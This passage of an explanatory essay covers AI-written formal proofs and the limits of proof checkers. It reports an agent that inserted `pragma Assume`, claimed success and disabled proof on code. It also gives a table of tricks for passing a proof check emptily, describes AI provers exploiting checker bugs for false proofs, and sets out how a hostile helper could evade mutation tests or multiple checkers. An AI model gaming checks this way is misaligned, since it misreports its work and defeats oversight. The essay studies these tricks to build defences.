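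Claude wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq over roughly 96 hours. Human experts had spent several months on a similar step, and one of them had started on this one and set it aside. Claude had their finished proof of the similar step as a template, and people explained the reasoning to it in a few places. The theorem covers only programs that finish, so it guarantees nothing about a server meant to run until someone switches it off. Claude found on its own that the template's method for programs that run forever doesn't work here, and it proved a counterexample.

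Kan and colleagues tested the AI system Aria on harder proofs, the 217 lemmas RustBelt uses to show that parts of Rust's standard library, including the mutex, use unsafe code safely. Without help from an expert, Aria proved all of them, along with 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, the logic RustBelt is built on. Earlier AI systems for Coq had typically proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, and those theorems were mostly easier.

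These results are weaker evidence about new software than the perfect scores suggest. Experts had already done a good part of the work by formulating every lemma and dividing the large theorems into manageable steps. Their proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. The experts also found the mutex bug because a proof failed, and Aria started from statements written after the repair. A smaller test partly addresses the concern about memorization, because Aria proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated to Lean, although Coq proofs of the originals existed.

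Benchmarks that require a model to write new code show more fully how well it can work from a given specification. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. It tests what they call vericoding, in which a model receives a specification and must return a program with a proof. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Solvers fill in much of the proof in both. The models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, where they have to write the proof out themselves.

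AI provers have improved since then. On reglang, a library of 318 theorems about formal languages, earlier provers managed barely one in eight, while Aria proved all 318. How the agent organises its work also matters. Li and colleagues tested four models on three sets of Lean tasks, one based on 108 real software libraries. In all twelve combinations of model and task set, planning the program and proof together raised the share of tasks solved by between 4.6 and 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods.

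### How to pass the check without proving anything

Philipp's agent cheated while writing ML-KEM, another encryption scheme. When it couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted `pragma Assume`, a command that makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. The supervisor noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this use of the command. Later the agent marked many pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof. Philipp couldn't ban that outright because some code, such as networking code, has to be excluded, so people still have to check each use.

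An agent can do this without bad intentions, because it looks for whatever makes the check succeed, and changing the claim can be easier than proving it. A hostile agent could use the same tricks more carefully.

Suppose the company wants a proof that saving an upload never changes an existing file:

for every folder F, upload u and file f in F, read(save(F, u), f) = read(F, f).

A helper that can edit the whole project has several ways to get an empty success.

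| Trick | Example | Why the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the specification | "the folder never has fewer files after a save" | overwriting a file doesn't change the number of files |
| Add an impossible condition | "if F has fewer than zero files, then ..." | no folder meets the condition, so there is nothing to prove |
| Change a definition | `read` now always returns an empty file | both sides of the equation are equal whatever `save` does |
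| Add an axiom | "assume that `save` never changes an existing file" | the proof just cites the assumption |
| Omit the goal | write `sorry` in Lean or `Admitted` in Rocq where the proof should be | the file still compiles, and Lean only prints a warning |

The changed definition is the hardest of these to spot, because the theorem still reads as the company wrote it. In a project with thousands of definitions, the altered one could be far from the theorem and look like a harmless simplification.

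### Locking the statement and listing the axioms

The first defence is to prevent the helper from changing the specification. The company stores its own copy of the theorem and every definition it uses, and checks the proof against that copy. Aria does something similar by checking after each turn that the agent hasn't dropped or altered any of the lemmas it was supposed to prove. It also blocks edits that add new imports, since a proof should use only what is already available.

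Even with a locked statement, the helper can assume what it was supposed to prove, so the company also needs an axiom audit. Proof assistants can trace a finished theorem back through every lemma it uses and list the axioms it depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. If the list for the upload theorem contains a fourth, such as "`save` never changes an existing file", the company rejects the proof. The audit also catches goals the helper left unproved, because Lean lists `sorry` as an axiom.

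Searching the text for forbidden words is less reliable. Aria blocks edits that contain `Admitted` or suspicious axioms, which gives the agent quick feedback. But Lean lets programmers define new notation and commands, which a determined helper could use to hide a forbidden word or change the meaning of a familiar symbol in the theorem.

Lean's comparator deals with this by comparing Lean's processed version of the files rather than their source text. The company writes a challenge file that contains the theorem without a proof, and the helper returns a solution file. The comparator processes both in a sandbox so that code in the helper's file can't interfere with the check. It then confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's proof kernel accepts the proof. If the helper redefined `read`,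 the first check would fail.

Anthropic used both checks on a far larger proof, a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that a team of agents wrote in a little under two weeks. The proof relies only on the three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The comparison worked so well because people had already agreed on the statement, which fits on one line. A company with a new upload service would first have to write a reference statement of its own.

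### Testing the specification on broken programs

If the specification was too weak when the company locked it, the comparator will preserve that weakness. Li and colleagues address this for their benchmark by testing each specification in three ways. They check that the original library's behaviour satisfies the specification, and that the specification rejects mutants, which are versions of the program with a deliberate change in behaviour. They also use a language model to look for specifications that are trivial or irrelevant.

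For the upload service, the company could write a mutant that saves every upload over the oldest file. The weakened specification about the number of files accepts this mutant, which shows that the specification is too weak. A specification with an impossible condition accepts every mutant. The original specification rejects the overwriting mutant but accepts one that never saves anything, because the existing files stay unchanged. The company would need to add a requirement that the folder contains the upload afterwards.

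The mutants have to be paired with the first test, which tries the specification on a program that works. Without that test, a specification that no program can satisfy would look perfect, because it rejects every mutant.

This kind of test could have caught the SSH mistake earlier. Swapping two inputs is a typical mutation, and it would have shown that the contracts in Philipp's project didn't enforce the order of the inputs, because they accepted the program with either order.

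But a specification can reject many mutants and still accept another. If the helper writes the specification and knows which mutants the company will try, it can write one that rejects those mutants but accepts a different flaw. Philipp similarly points out that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. The most informative checks in his project came from outside, such as published test values and programs that other people had written.

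### Will people read specifications instead of code?

Much of the hope for AI-written proofs depends on having a machine check the code and the proof, so that people need to read only the specification, which should be shorter. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes several companies that are building such systems and notes that someone must first write down how an application should behave.

In the projects above, people did less of this writing than one might expect.

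| Project | Who wrote the specification |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Claude, from fuzz tests |
| SPARK security software | the agents, with human review |
| Compiler step | experts defined the languages, and the theorem follows their earlier one |
| Aria | experts, over about a decade |

The two projects with specifications written by experts are also the only two that reused existing theory. Where the software was new, the agent wrote its own contracts and a person reviewed them. Reviewing contracts is still better than reviewing the code if the contracts are short and the reviewer knows what they should contain. FrodoKEM shows the risk, because its encoder was wrong even though the reviewer had the published standard.

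The other difficulty is the length of the statements people must review. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A theorem in mathematics may take a few lines to state, but a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument by hand. It also had Claude produce a document with the Lean source next to an English version of each theorem, which made the review faster. This document helps only reviewers who can read Lean, because anyone who reads only the English has to trust Claude's translation.

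Even a thousand lines may leave out part of what the theorem depends on. SP1 is a virtual machine whose runs others can verify cryptographically. For a proof about SP1, the Ethereum Foundation says users must trust, among other things, the theorem statements, any axioms, the official description of the RISC-V processor, and the tools that translate this description and SP1's code into Lean. Specifications can also be long. The abstract specification of seL4 is more than half as long as the kernel's C code.

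Models might become good enough at writing specifications that people only need to spot-check them. According to a summary by ScienceToStartup, researchers judged Claude's own specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER, while automatic scoring against reference specifications accepted 81.3%. The gap could come partly from correct specifications that are hard to match mechanically and partly from reviewers who were too generous. But someone had already described each problem clearly and written a reference answer.

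Reading specifications is the least burden when many programs share one. GNATprove generates the proof obligations for run-time errors automatically, because "no read outside the array" means the same in a video player as in a messaging client. Experts can examine such a rule once, and thousands of companies can then rely on it. This may be why the agents proved so much about crashes and so little about protocols. The upload service can get the guarantee against run-time errors with little effort, but its rule about who may open a shared album is unique to the service, so its own staff would have to read that specification, in a language that few of them know.

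## What if the checker itself is wrong?

Suppose the upload service's staff have read the specification, confirmed that nobody changed it, and seen the checker accept the helper's proof. They now depend on the claim that the trusted computing base has no flaw that would let a false proof through, and no longer on the claim that the service's code lacks a certain flaw. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that the new claim is also an absence claim. A checker is a program, and no number of correctly rejected proofs shows that it will reject the next bad one.

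The new claim is still easier to defend. The service's code may change every week, and only its owners look at it. A proof kernel is usually much smaller and changes less, and thousands of projects share it, so an hour spent examining it benefits all of them. Sharing also helps attackers, because one flaw in the kernel can be enough to certify any program.

If a flaw in the checker lets someone prove both a statement A and its negation, they can prove any statement at all, such as "the upload service is safe". Since A is proved, "A is true or the upload service is safe" follows. Since the negation of A is also proved, the second half of that statement must be true. Lean's users call such a contradiction a proof of False, and they call a kernel bug that allows one a soundness bug. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration, describes soundness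 bugs as rare "but not entirely non-existent".

### The layers beneath a verified program

| Layer | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | accepts or rejects the proof | it accepts a proof of False |
| Specification | states the property | it leaves out a requirement, as IronFleet's did |
| Compiler | turns the proved source code into machine code | the machine code behaves differently from the source |
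| Runtime | supplies memory and files while the program runs | it hands out less memory than the program asked for |
| Hardware | carries out the instructions | the chip doesn't match its description |

The kernel is a program too, with its own compiler, runtime and hardware, and a fault in any of these can make it accept a bad proof.

Some proofs depend on fewer layers. For example, the proofs for the 123 open-source libraries are about machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler. Other proofs depend on more layers, such as those that use Lean's command `native_decide`. It lets a proof use the result of compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel compute it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this adds the entire compiler to the trusted computing base.

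The security company Trail of Bits found a mismatch in Lean between the logical definition of a function that cuts a piece out of a text and the version compiled for speed. For one extreme input, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled version gave the whole original. Together the two results "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* derives the theorem from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of axioms for the proof includes an extra one for the compiled result, so a company that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the mismatch within about three hours and the mismatch itself within five days.

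Compilers for ordinary programs have many bugs. Lebar (2026), in *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, reports spending more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and finding hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, which Rust's compiler uses. Many of them made LLVM produce wrong machine code.

### Kernel bugs in Rocq and Lean

In 2026, people using Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant that checked the proofs for the 123 libraries.

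In July, Patrick Hulin found the first of a series of bugs in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean lets the author of a proof run programs that help build it, and a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and according to Lean's (2026) release notes of 22 July, such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator, which checks a helper's solution against a locked statement, was not vulnerable.

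Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's file, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

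The disproof was false. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation. Lean lets people define types whose values contain collections of other values of that type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. In one unusual case the kernel failed to check part of such a definition. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source files, does check that part, so the bug could appear only when a program sent the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

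This bug could get past comparator, as Lean's release notes of the same day acknowledge. Locking the statement and listing the axioms don't help if the kernel wrongly accepts the proof.

Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it accepted the file because of an unrelated bug of its own. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar had used a slightly older version. The disproof exploited both bugs by placing an expression that this version of nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel skipped. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

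The developers then examined the kernel more closely. Lean's notes of 10 August list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one further possible case. Two of the five could get past comparator. Three more fixes followed on 21 August, for bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons and combined them, so its answer to a question could depend on what it had compared before.
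- A test that should have rejected a malformed expression answered "no" instead, which made the kernel skip a safeguard.
- The runtime counts how many references point to each object, so that it can free the object once the count falls to zero. An attacker with enough memory could push the count past its maximum, and the runtime would free memory that was still in use.

### A memory error underneath a verified zlib

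A different fault in Lean's runtime had already been found in the spring. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of their main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip using Claude. The researcher first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early because it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program more than 105 million times.

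They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it. One was in the runtime, which adds a few bytes for its own records whenever a program requests memory for an array. If the request is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to a small number. The program then receives a tiny block and writes past its end. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug, and a fix was pending when the researcher described it.

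The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archive headers. Nobody had proved anything about that code. If a small file's header listed several exabytes of contents, the program would run out of memory and crash.

A fuzzing run that finds no bugs is usually weak evidence that none exist. Here the same run found bugs in both the runtime and the unproved part of the program, so it could detect at least some bugs. But the lack of memory errors isn't entirely due to the theorem about compression, because Lean is memory-safe and would have prevented most of them anyway.

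### The eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler

Many checkers, including Rust's compiler and the eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, work without a written proof. In December 2026 Anthropic reported soundness problems in both.

Claude found more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier by writing informal correctness proofs. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (roughly, "Linux, there are questions for your inspector"), describes one that had been there since 2020. The verifier drew a conclusion about a whole pointer from a comparison of only 32 bits. It could therefore approve a program that made a forbidden read, which gave an ordinary user a way to gain higher privileges.

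Maintainers have fixed that bug. Antipov says they have received all the other reports and have been releasing fixes for several months. The total is Anthropic's own count, and attackers can't always exploit an error in the verifier's reasoning.

Claude found several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler. Help Net Security reports that one of them let a program written entirely in safe Rust access memory it had already freed, and that the maintainers were still working on a patch at publication.

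The Rust finding barely affects Google's results for Android, because programmers who want working code are unlikely to write such a program by accident. It matters more to a company that accepts Rust code from a helper it doesn't trust. If the company forbids `unsafe` and takes the compiler's approval as a certificate, a hostile helper could deliberately write a program that the compiler wrongly accepts, so the company should also run the code in a sandbox.

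### Rare bugs and determined searches

For decades, the usual answer to worries about kernel bugs was that honest users would almost never encounter one. That was reasonable, because a mathematician's mistake usually fails in an ordinary way and would match a fault in the kernel only by very bad luck. Lean's notes of 14 September still make this distinction. The three bugs that Selsam reported need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people checking their own work.

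An AI system that searches for anything the checker accepts can end up exploiting a bug in the checker, even if nobody designed it to cheat. If it is trained by reward, it gets the same reward for a false proof that passes as for a real one. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a command called `apply?` report success although the kernel had never checked the finished theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that at least three proofs that the developers of the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed as successes depended on this bug.

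More search can make this worse. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tested provers on 659 problems and then audited every success for hidden gaps. These are the results for one prover when generating whole proofs at once, with a smaller budget and one four times as large.

| Budget | Accepted proofs | Real proofs | Proofs that relied on the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 13 | 9 | 4 |
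| Larger | 18 | 10 | 8 |

The larger budget added one real proof and four false ones. A more powerful search method produced 11 false proofs with the smaller budget and 19 with the larger. These small numbers come from one prover, and two others in the study produced no false proofs. Still, a company that counted only accepted proofs would have thought the prover had improved far more than it had.

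The bug in this experiment was easy to catch because Lean's list of axioms showed that each false proof had a gap. Checking that list may not expose a bug in the kernel itself.

### Keeping the kernel small

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and a new one could appear tomorrow. But the question in his title is a good one, because the July bug was in the code for nested types in Lean's kernel.

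Isabelle's standard library handles types such as trees outside the kernel. It builds a tree type from simpler definitions and proves that trees have the expected properties, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in the code that builds the type normally leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem, so users don't have to trust that code. However, the computer has to do more work, because it must construct and check many small steps each time someone defines a type.

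The same reasoning favours proof-carrying designs over the eBPF verifier, which is complicated because it has to analyse programs by itself. But a small checker can still have bugs. The checker in BCF, the system that lets the eBPF verifier accept proofs from outside the kernel, had 13. Being small also doesn't protect a checker from a runtime that frees its memory at the wrong moment.

### How much does a second checker help?

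Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the probability that a false proof gets past both is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If the second checker is a copy of the first in another programming language, it may have the same faults, in which case the probability stays at 1/1,000. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz bug because its treatment of these types was ported from the official kernel.

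Now suppose the helper is looking for faults. Both checkers are public, so it can try false proofs on each of them separately. It needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find a fault in the first, and about 1,000 more to find one in the second. If it can put both faults into a single proof, the total is

1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 attempts,

and not the million that the first calculation suggests. A third checker would raise this to 3,000, not to a billion.

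The faults were independent in both cases. In the first case, they also had to coincide by chance, whereas the searcher combines them on purpose. So a second checker protects a company well only if it rejects any proof that uses the trick that fools the first. Kumar's file shows that a single proof can sometimes fool both.

The bugs of July and August give some idea of how well several checkers work in practice.

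| Bug in the official Lean checker | Would another checker have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type | nanoda yes, once its own bug was fixed; lean4lean no |
| Combined results of earlier comparisons | nanoda yes, for both known exploits |
| Test that answered "no" instead of rejecting | nanoda no; lean4lean probably yes |
| Reference count that overflowed | nanoda yes, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

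Someone who required current versions of all three checkers to accept a proof would probably have rejected every one of these. Either nanoda or lean4lean alone would have accepted at least one. The overflow also shows that checkers must be independent below the kernel, since checkers with different source code can still share a runtime or an arithmetic library. Lean's developers had to require a newer version of one such library because older versions could produce wrong results. According to Lean's notes of 21 August, kernels that don't use that library would catch the resulting errors.

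### Proving the checker correct

People can also verify the checker itself. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to prove that a checker for a large part of Coq's own logic is correct. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light with a proof of soundness that extends down to the machine code, so its users don't have to trust the compiler that produced that code.

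A proof like this rules out implementation errors, such as a missing check, but it doesn't establish that the logic itself is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kang and Kim explain why consistency is all a safety claim needs from the logic. Suppose a logic proves that no input makes a program misbehave, but some input does make it misbehave after a finite number of steps. Writing out those steps gives a proof in the same logic that the program misbehaves. The logic then proves both a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent. Therefore, if a logic is consistent, its safety theorems are true.

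Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger logic may be able to prove it, but then people have to trust the stronger logic. Sozeau and colleagues, for example, had to assume that every computation in Coq's logic finishes. Coq can't prove this about itself, because it implies that Coq's logic is consistent. This limit is unlikely to let an attacker into the upload service. Lean's developers attribute the Collatz bug to the implementation, not the underlying theory, and a proved checker would be designed to exclude implementation errors.

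### Public tests and repeated checks

Few people use checkers that have been proved correct, so most depend on ordinary ones that improve as people attack them. Lean's developers added one of OpenAI's exploits to their tests, where other checkers' developers can use it too. After the Collatz disproof, they promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. Testing is still a search for flaws, though, and a test suite contains only the tricks that someone has thought of and shared.

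Certificates have an advantage over reviews because a company that stores its proofs can recheck them all after each fix to the checker. Proofs that don't rely on the bug should pass again, apart from some that need small changes for the new version, and a proof that relied on it will fail. The company doesn't have to work out which of its programs might be affected, as it would after learning that a human reviewer had been careless. But rechecking can't undo what a program did before the fix. If an attacker used an eBPF bug to take control of a server last year, the fixed verifier will reject the program the next time someone loads it, but the attacker may still control the server.

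## Which absence claims can be recast, and which cannot?

Even a perfect checker can't establish every absence claim. A sandbox can stop the upload service from writing outside its folder, but it can't make the service reply to a customer. It also can't show that a reply reveals nothing about someone else's photographs. Computer scientists have a theory of how such claims differ, which helps predict where a restricted design can supply a certificate.

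### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that have it. They distinguish two basic kinds of property.

A safety property rules out some bad event. A run that violates it does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. "The service never overwrites an existing file" is a safety property because an overwrite happens at a particular step.

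A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually, as in "every upload eventually gets a reply". No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the reply could still come at the next step.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program returns the correct sum" means "it never returns a wrong sum" and "it eventually returns".

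### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor watches a program run and stops it before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and most of an operating system's protections work this way. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof follows from three limits on a monitor. It has access only to the current run, so it can't base a decision on what the program would have done with other inputs. It can't predict later steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule, even if those steps might have made up for it. And it has to act after a finite number of steps. A rule that a monitor can enforce under these limits is a safety property by definition.

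One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read" and permits everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read", and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

Monitors can't enforce every safety property, though. "No customer waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because the customer keeps waiting after the program is stopped. A monitor can enforce "no request takes more than a million steps" by stopping the program at the limit, but then the customer gets no thumbnail. Similarly, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver them. Later researchers showed that monitors that can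 also insert or suppress a program's actions can enforce some properties beyond safety.

### Proving that a program finishes

Someone who can examine a program before it runs can prove properties that a monitor can't enforce, such as that a loop finishes. This proof requires a ranking function as well as an invariant, because an endless loop can also preserve an invariant. The ranking function is a whole number that never drops below zero and gets smaller in every round. Since it can't keep shrinking forever, the loop must end.

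For the loop that summed an array of *n* numbers, *n* − *i* is a ranking function. The invariant 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* keeps it from dropping below zero, and each round adds 1 to *i*, so

n − (i + 1) < n − i.

The ranking function starts at *n* and falls by one each round, so the loop ends after *n* rounds. It serves as a certificate because a checker only has to confirm these facts about a single round.

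Finding a ranking function can be very hard. For the halving and tripling loop in the Collatz conjecture, the number itself doesn't work as one because it sometimes rises, and nobody has found another quantity that always falls.

A total language avoids the search by admitting only programs whose form guarantees that they finish. In Rocq, a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input, such as the rest of a list. This rule excludes programs that finish for subtler reasons, as well as a web server's main loop, which has to run until someone switches it off. A programmer would therefore write the code for each request in the total language and keep the main loop outside it.

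A program that finishes can still take too long. A search through 2^300 combinations has a valid ranking function but would not finish within a customer's lifetime. In practice, a limit on steps might help the company more, even though it sometimes stops useful work.

### Why one run can't show that a secret stays secret

Suppose `secret` is 1 if a customer has a private album and 0 otherwise, and a stranger can see what the following program prints.

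```
shown := 0
if secret = 1:
    shown := 1
print shown
```

The program never copies `secret` into `shown`, but it reveals the secret through the branch. If the third line were `shown := 0`, the program would be harmless.

| Third line | Prints if `secret` is 0 | Prints if `secret` is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `shown := 1` | 0 | 1 |
| `shown := 0` | 0 | 0 |

If the secret is 0, the third line doesn't run, so the two programs take the same steps and nothing in that run can show which one is leaking. A monitor could stop the leaky program when it reaches the third line, but that would also reveal the secret, because the stranger would get a 0 in one case and no answer in the other.

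"No secret leaks" is therefore a property of a program's whole set of runs, not of single runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a property a hyperproperty. The best-known example is noninterference, which in its simplest form requires that any two runs with the same public inputs look the same to an outsider, whatever the secrets are. Another is the requirement that the average response time over all runs be below one second, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

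A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "print nothing after testing a secret". This is a safety property, and it stops both versions of the program above.

### Types that track secrets

An information-flow type system checks the program's text, including branches that a given run doesn't take. The programmer labels each variable public or secret. The checker treats a value as secret if any part of the expression that produced it is secret, or if the program computed it inside a branch that depends on a secret. It rejects any assignment of a secret value to a public variable.

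In the four-line program, the number 1 is public, but the assignment on the third line is inside a branch that depends on `secret`. The checker therefore treats the assigned value as secret and rejects the program, because `shown` is public.

The soundness proof for such a system uses the invariant that if two runs start with the same public values, those values still match between the runs after each accepted step. But many versions of the theorem ignore whether the program finishes. A program that loops forever when `secret` is 1 can then pass the check, even though its failure to finish reveals the secret.

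The checker also rejects the harmless version, whose third line assigns 0. A more precise method combines two copies of the program into one, gives them the same public inputs but different secrets, and tries to prove that their outputs always agree. This agreement is a safety property of the combined program, so the usual tools for invariants apply. The method can accept the harmless version, but the proof has to cover a program twice as large.

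### Leaks that the model leaves out

Suppose the link to a shared album contains a secret code of twenty characters from an alphabet of 64. There are 2^120 possible codes, far too many to guess. But the service compares a visitor's guess with the code one character at a time, and refuses access at the first difference. It takes slightly longer to refuse a guess whose first character is right. An attacker who can measure this needs at most 64 guesses to find the first character, then at most 64 for the next, so the whole code takes at most

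20 × 64 = 1,280 guesses.

In practice, the attacker would repeat each guess many times to average out other delays. The comparison always gives the correct answer, so a proof about the program's inputs and outputs would not rule out the leak, because it doesn't model running time.

Adding a clock to the model isn't straightforward, because running time depends on the processor. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a program that multiplies an attacker's input by a secret. Some processors multiply by zero faster, so the running time reveals something about the secret. On other processors, the program always takes the same time.

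Spectre attacks exploit a more surprising feature of processors. Consider this code, in which `A` and `B` are arrays:

```
if input < size:
    y := A[input]
    z := B[y]
```

The processor may have to wait for `size` to arrive from memory. To save time, it guesses that the condition is true and carries on, which is called speculative execution. If an attacker has supplied an input that is too large, the processor reads a byte beyond the end of `A`. Suppose this is a secret byte with the value 83. The processor then reads `B[83]`, which puts that part of `B` into the cache, a small, fast memory. When `size` arrives, the processor discards `y` and `z`, but that part of `B` stays in the cache. The attacker times reads from different parts of `B`, finds that the part around position 83 loads fastest, and so learns about the secret byte.

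A proof that this program never reads outside `A` still holds in its model, where the program checks the condition before reading. *Spectre Attacks* (2018), which introduced the attack, points out that speculative execution breaks the assumptions behind many protections, including the separation between processes.

Google's Chrome browser had relied partly on language rules to keep websites' data apart. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) found that untrusted code could read all the memory of the process it ran in, and they knew of no comprehensive remedy in software. Chrome switched to relying on separate processes.

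### Constant-time code and the compiler

Programmers guard encryption code against timing leaks with constant-time programming. The code may not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or pass a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs. A checker can test these rules without timing the code, by confirming that two runs with different secrets take the same branches and use the same addresses.

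Suppose the code has to return *x* if a secret bit is 1 and *y* if it is 0. An ordinary program would branch on the bit. A constant-time program turns the bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and computes

(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

With *x* = 1100 and *y* = 0101, the mask 1111 gives 1100 and the mask 0000 gives 0101. The program runs the same instructions in both cases.

But compilers can recognise this arithmetic and replace it with a branch. In *Breaking Bad*, Moritz Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM. In 44,604 experiments, they ran the compiled routines with different keys and compared the steps. They reported problems to the developers of five libraries. Some were already in the source code, but compilers had introduced others, even where the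 source had been formally proved free of such leaks. Each experiment involved only eight runs, so the results can't show that the other three libraries are free of leaks.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new LLVM operation for keeping such a selection free of branches. The operation was under review at the time, and Alexandre (2026), in *[ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64*, was still revising part of it in May 2026.

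### Checking code for speculative leaks

Constant-time code can still leak during speculation. *SPECTECTOR* (2018) defines a program as secure if speculation reveals nothing that ordinary execution doesn't already reveal. According to *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025), several implementations of encryption designed to resist quantum computers have adopted a speculative version of the constant-time rules, but code that follows it is even harder to write than ordinary constant-time code.

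Priya (2026), in *VellSSLH*, automates part of this work for encryption code in C. Besides "public" and "secret", the type system has a third label, "transient", for values that are public in normal execution but may be secret if the processor has guessed wrongly. The byte that the Spectre example reads from `A` is transient. Before a transient value can reach an address or a public output, the compiler combines it with a flag:

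protected value = value OR flag.

The flag is all zeros if the program is on the right path and all ones if it isn't. A value such as 0101 stays the same on the right path, but every value becomes 1111 on the wrong path, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Secret values don't need this protection, because the checker doesn't let them reach an address or a public output.

Priya proved in Rocq that every program the checker accepts is free of speculative leaks of this kind. The 24 compiled encryption routines ran about 4% faster on average than with LLVM's own protection, which masks values less selectively, though eight ran slower.

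The proof covers LLVM's intermediate code, which the compiler later turns into machine code. In that last stage, the compiler may run out of registers and move values to memory, and reading them back can create a new leak. Priya's compiler therefore keeps the flag out of memory, but the finished program's security still depends on unproved assumptions about the compiler and processor. *dfence* (2026) reports the same limitation for a related type system, whose guarantee holds only for the source code unless the compiler preserves it.

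### Contracts for processors

All these checks assume that the processor leaks only certain information. A leakage contract states this assumption by listing what a program's timing may depend on, such as the address of each memory access. Programmers can then prove that secrets don't affect anything on the list, and chip designers can prove that timing depends on nothing else.

One of Reineke's examples is a simple processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract is "every division may reveal its divisor". A program that divides a secret by 7 is secure under this contract because the divisor is always 7, but one that divides 7 by a secret is insecure.

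The guarantee has two halves:

- the program's secrets don't affect anything that the contract lists
- the processor's timing depends only on what the contract lists and on its state at the start.

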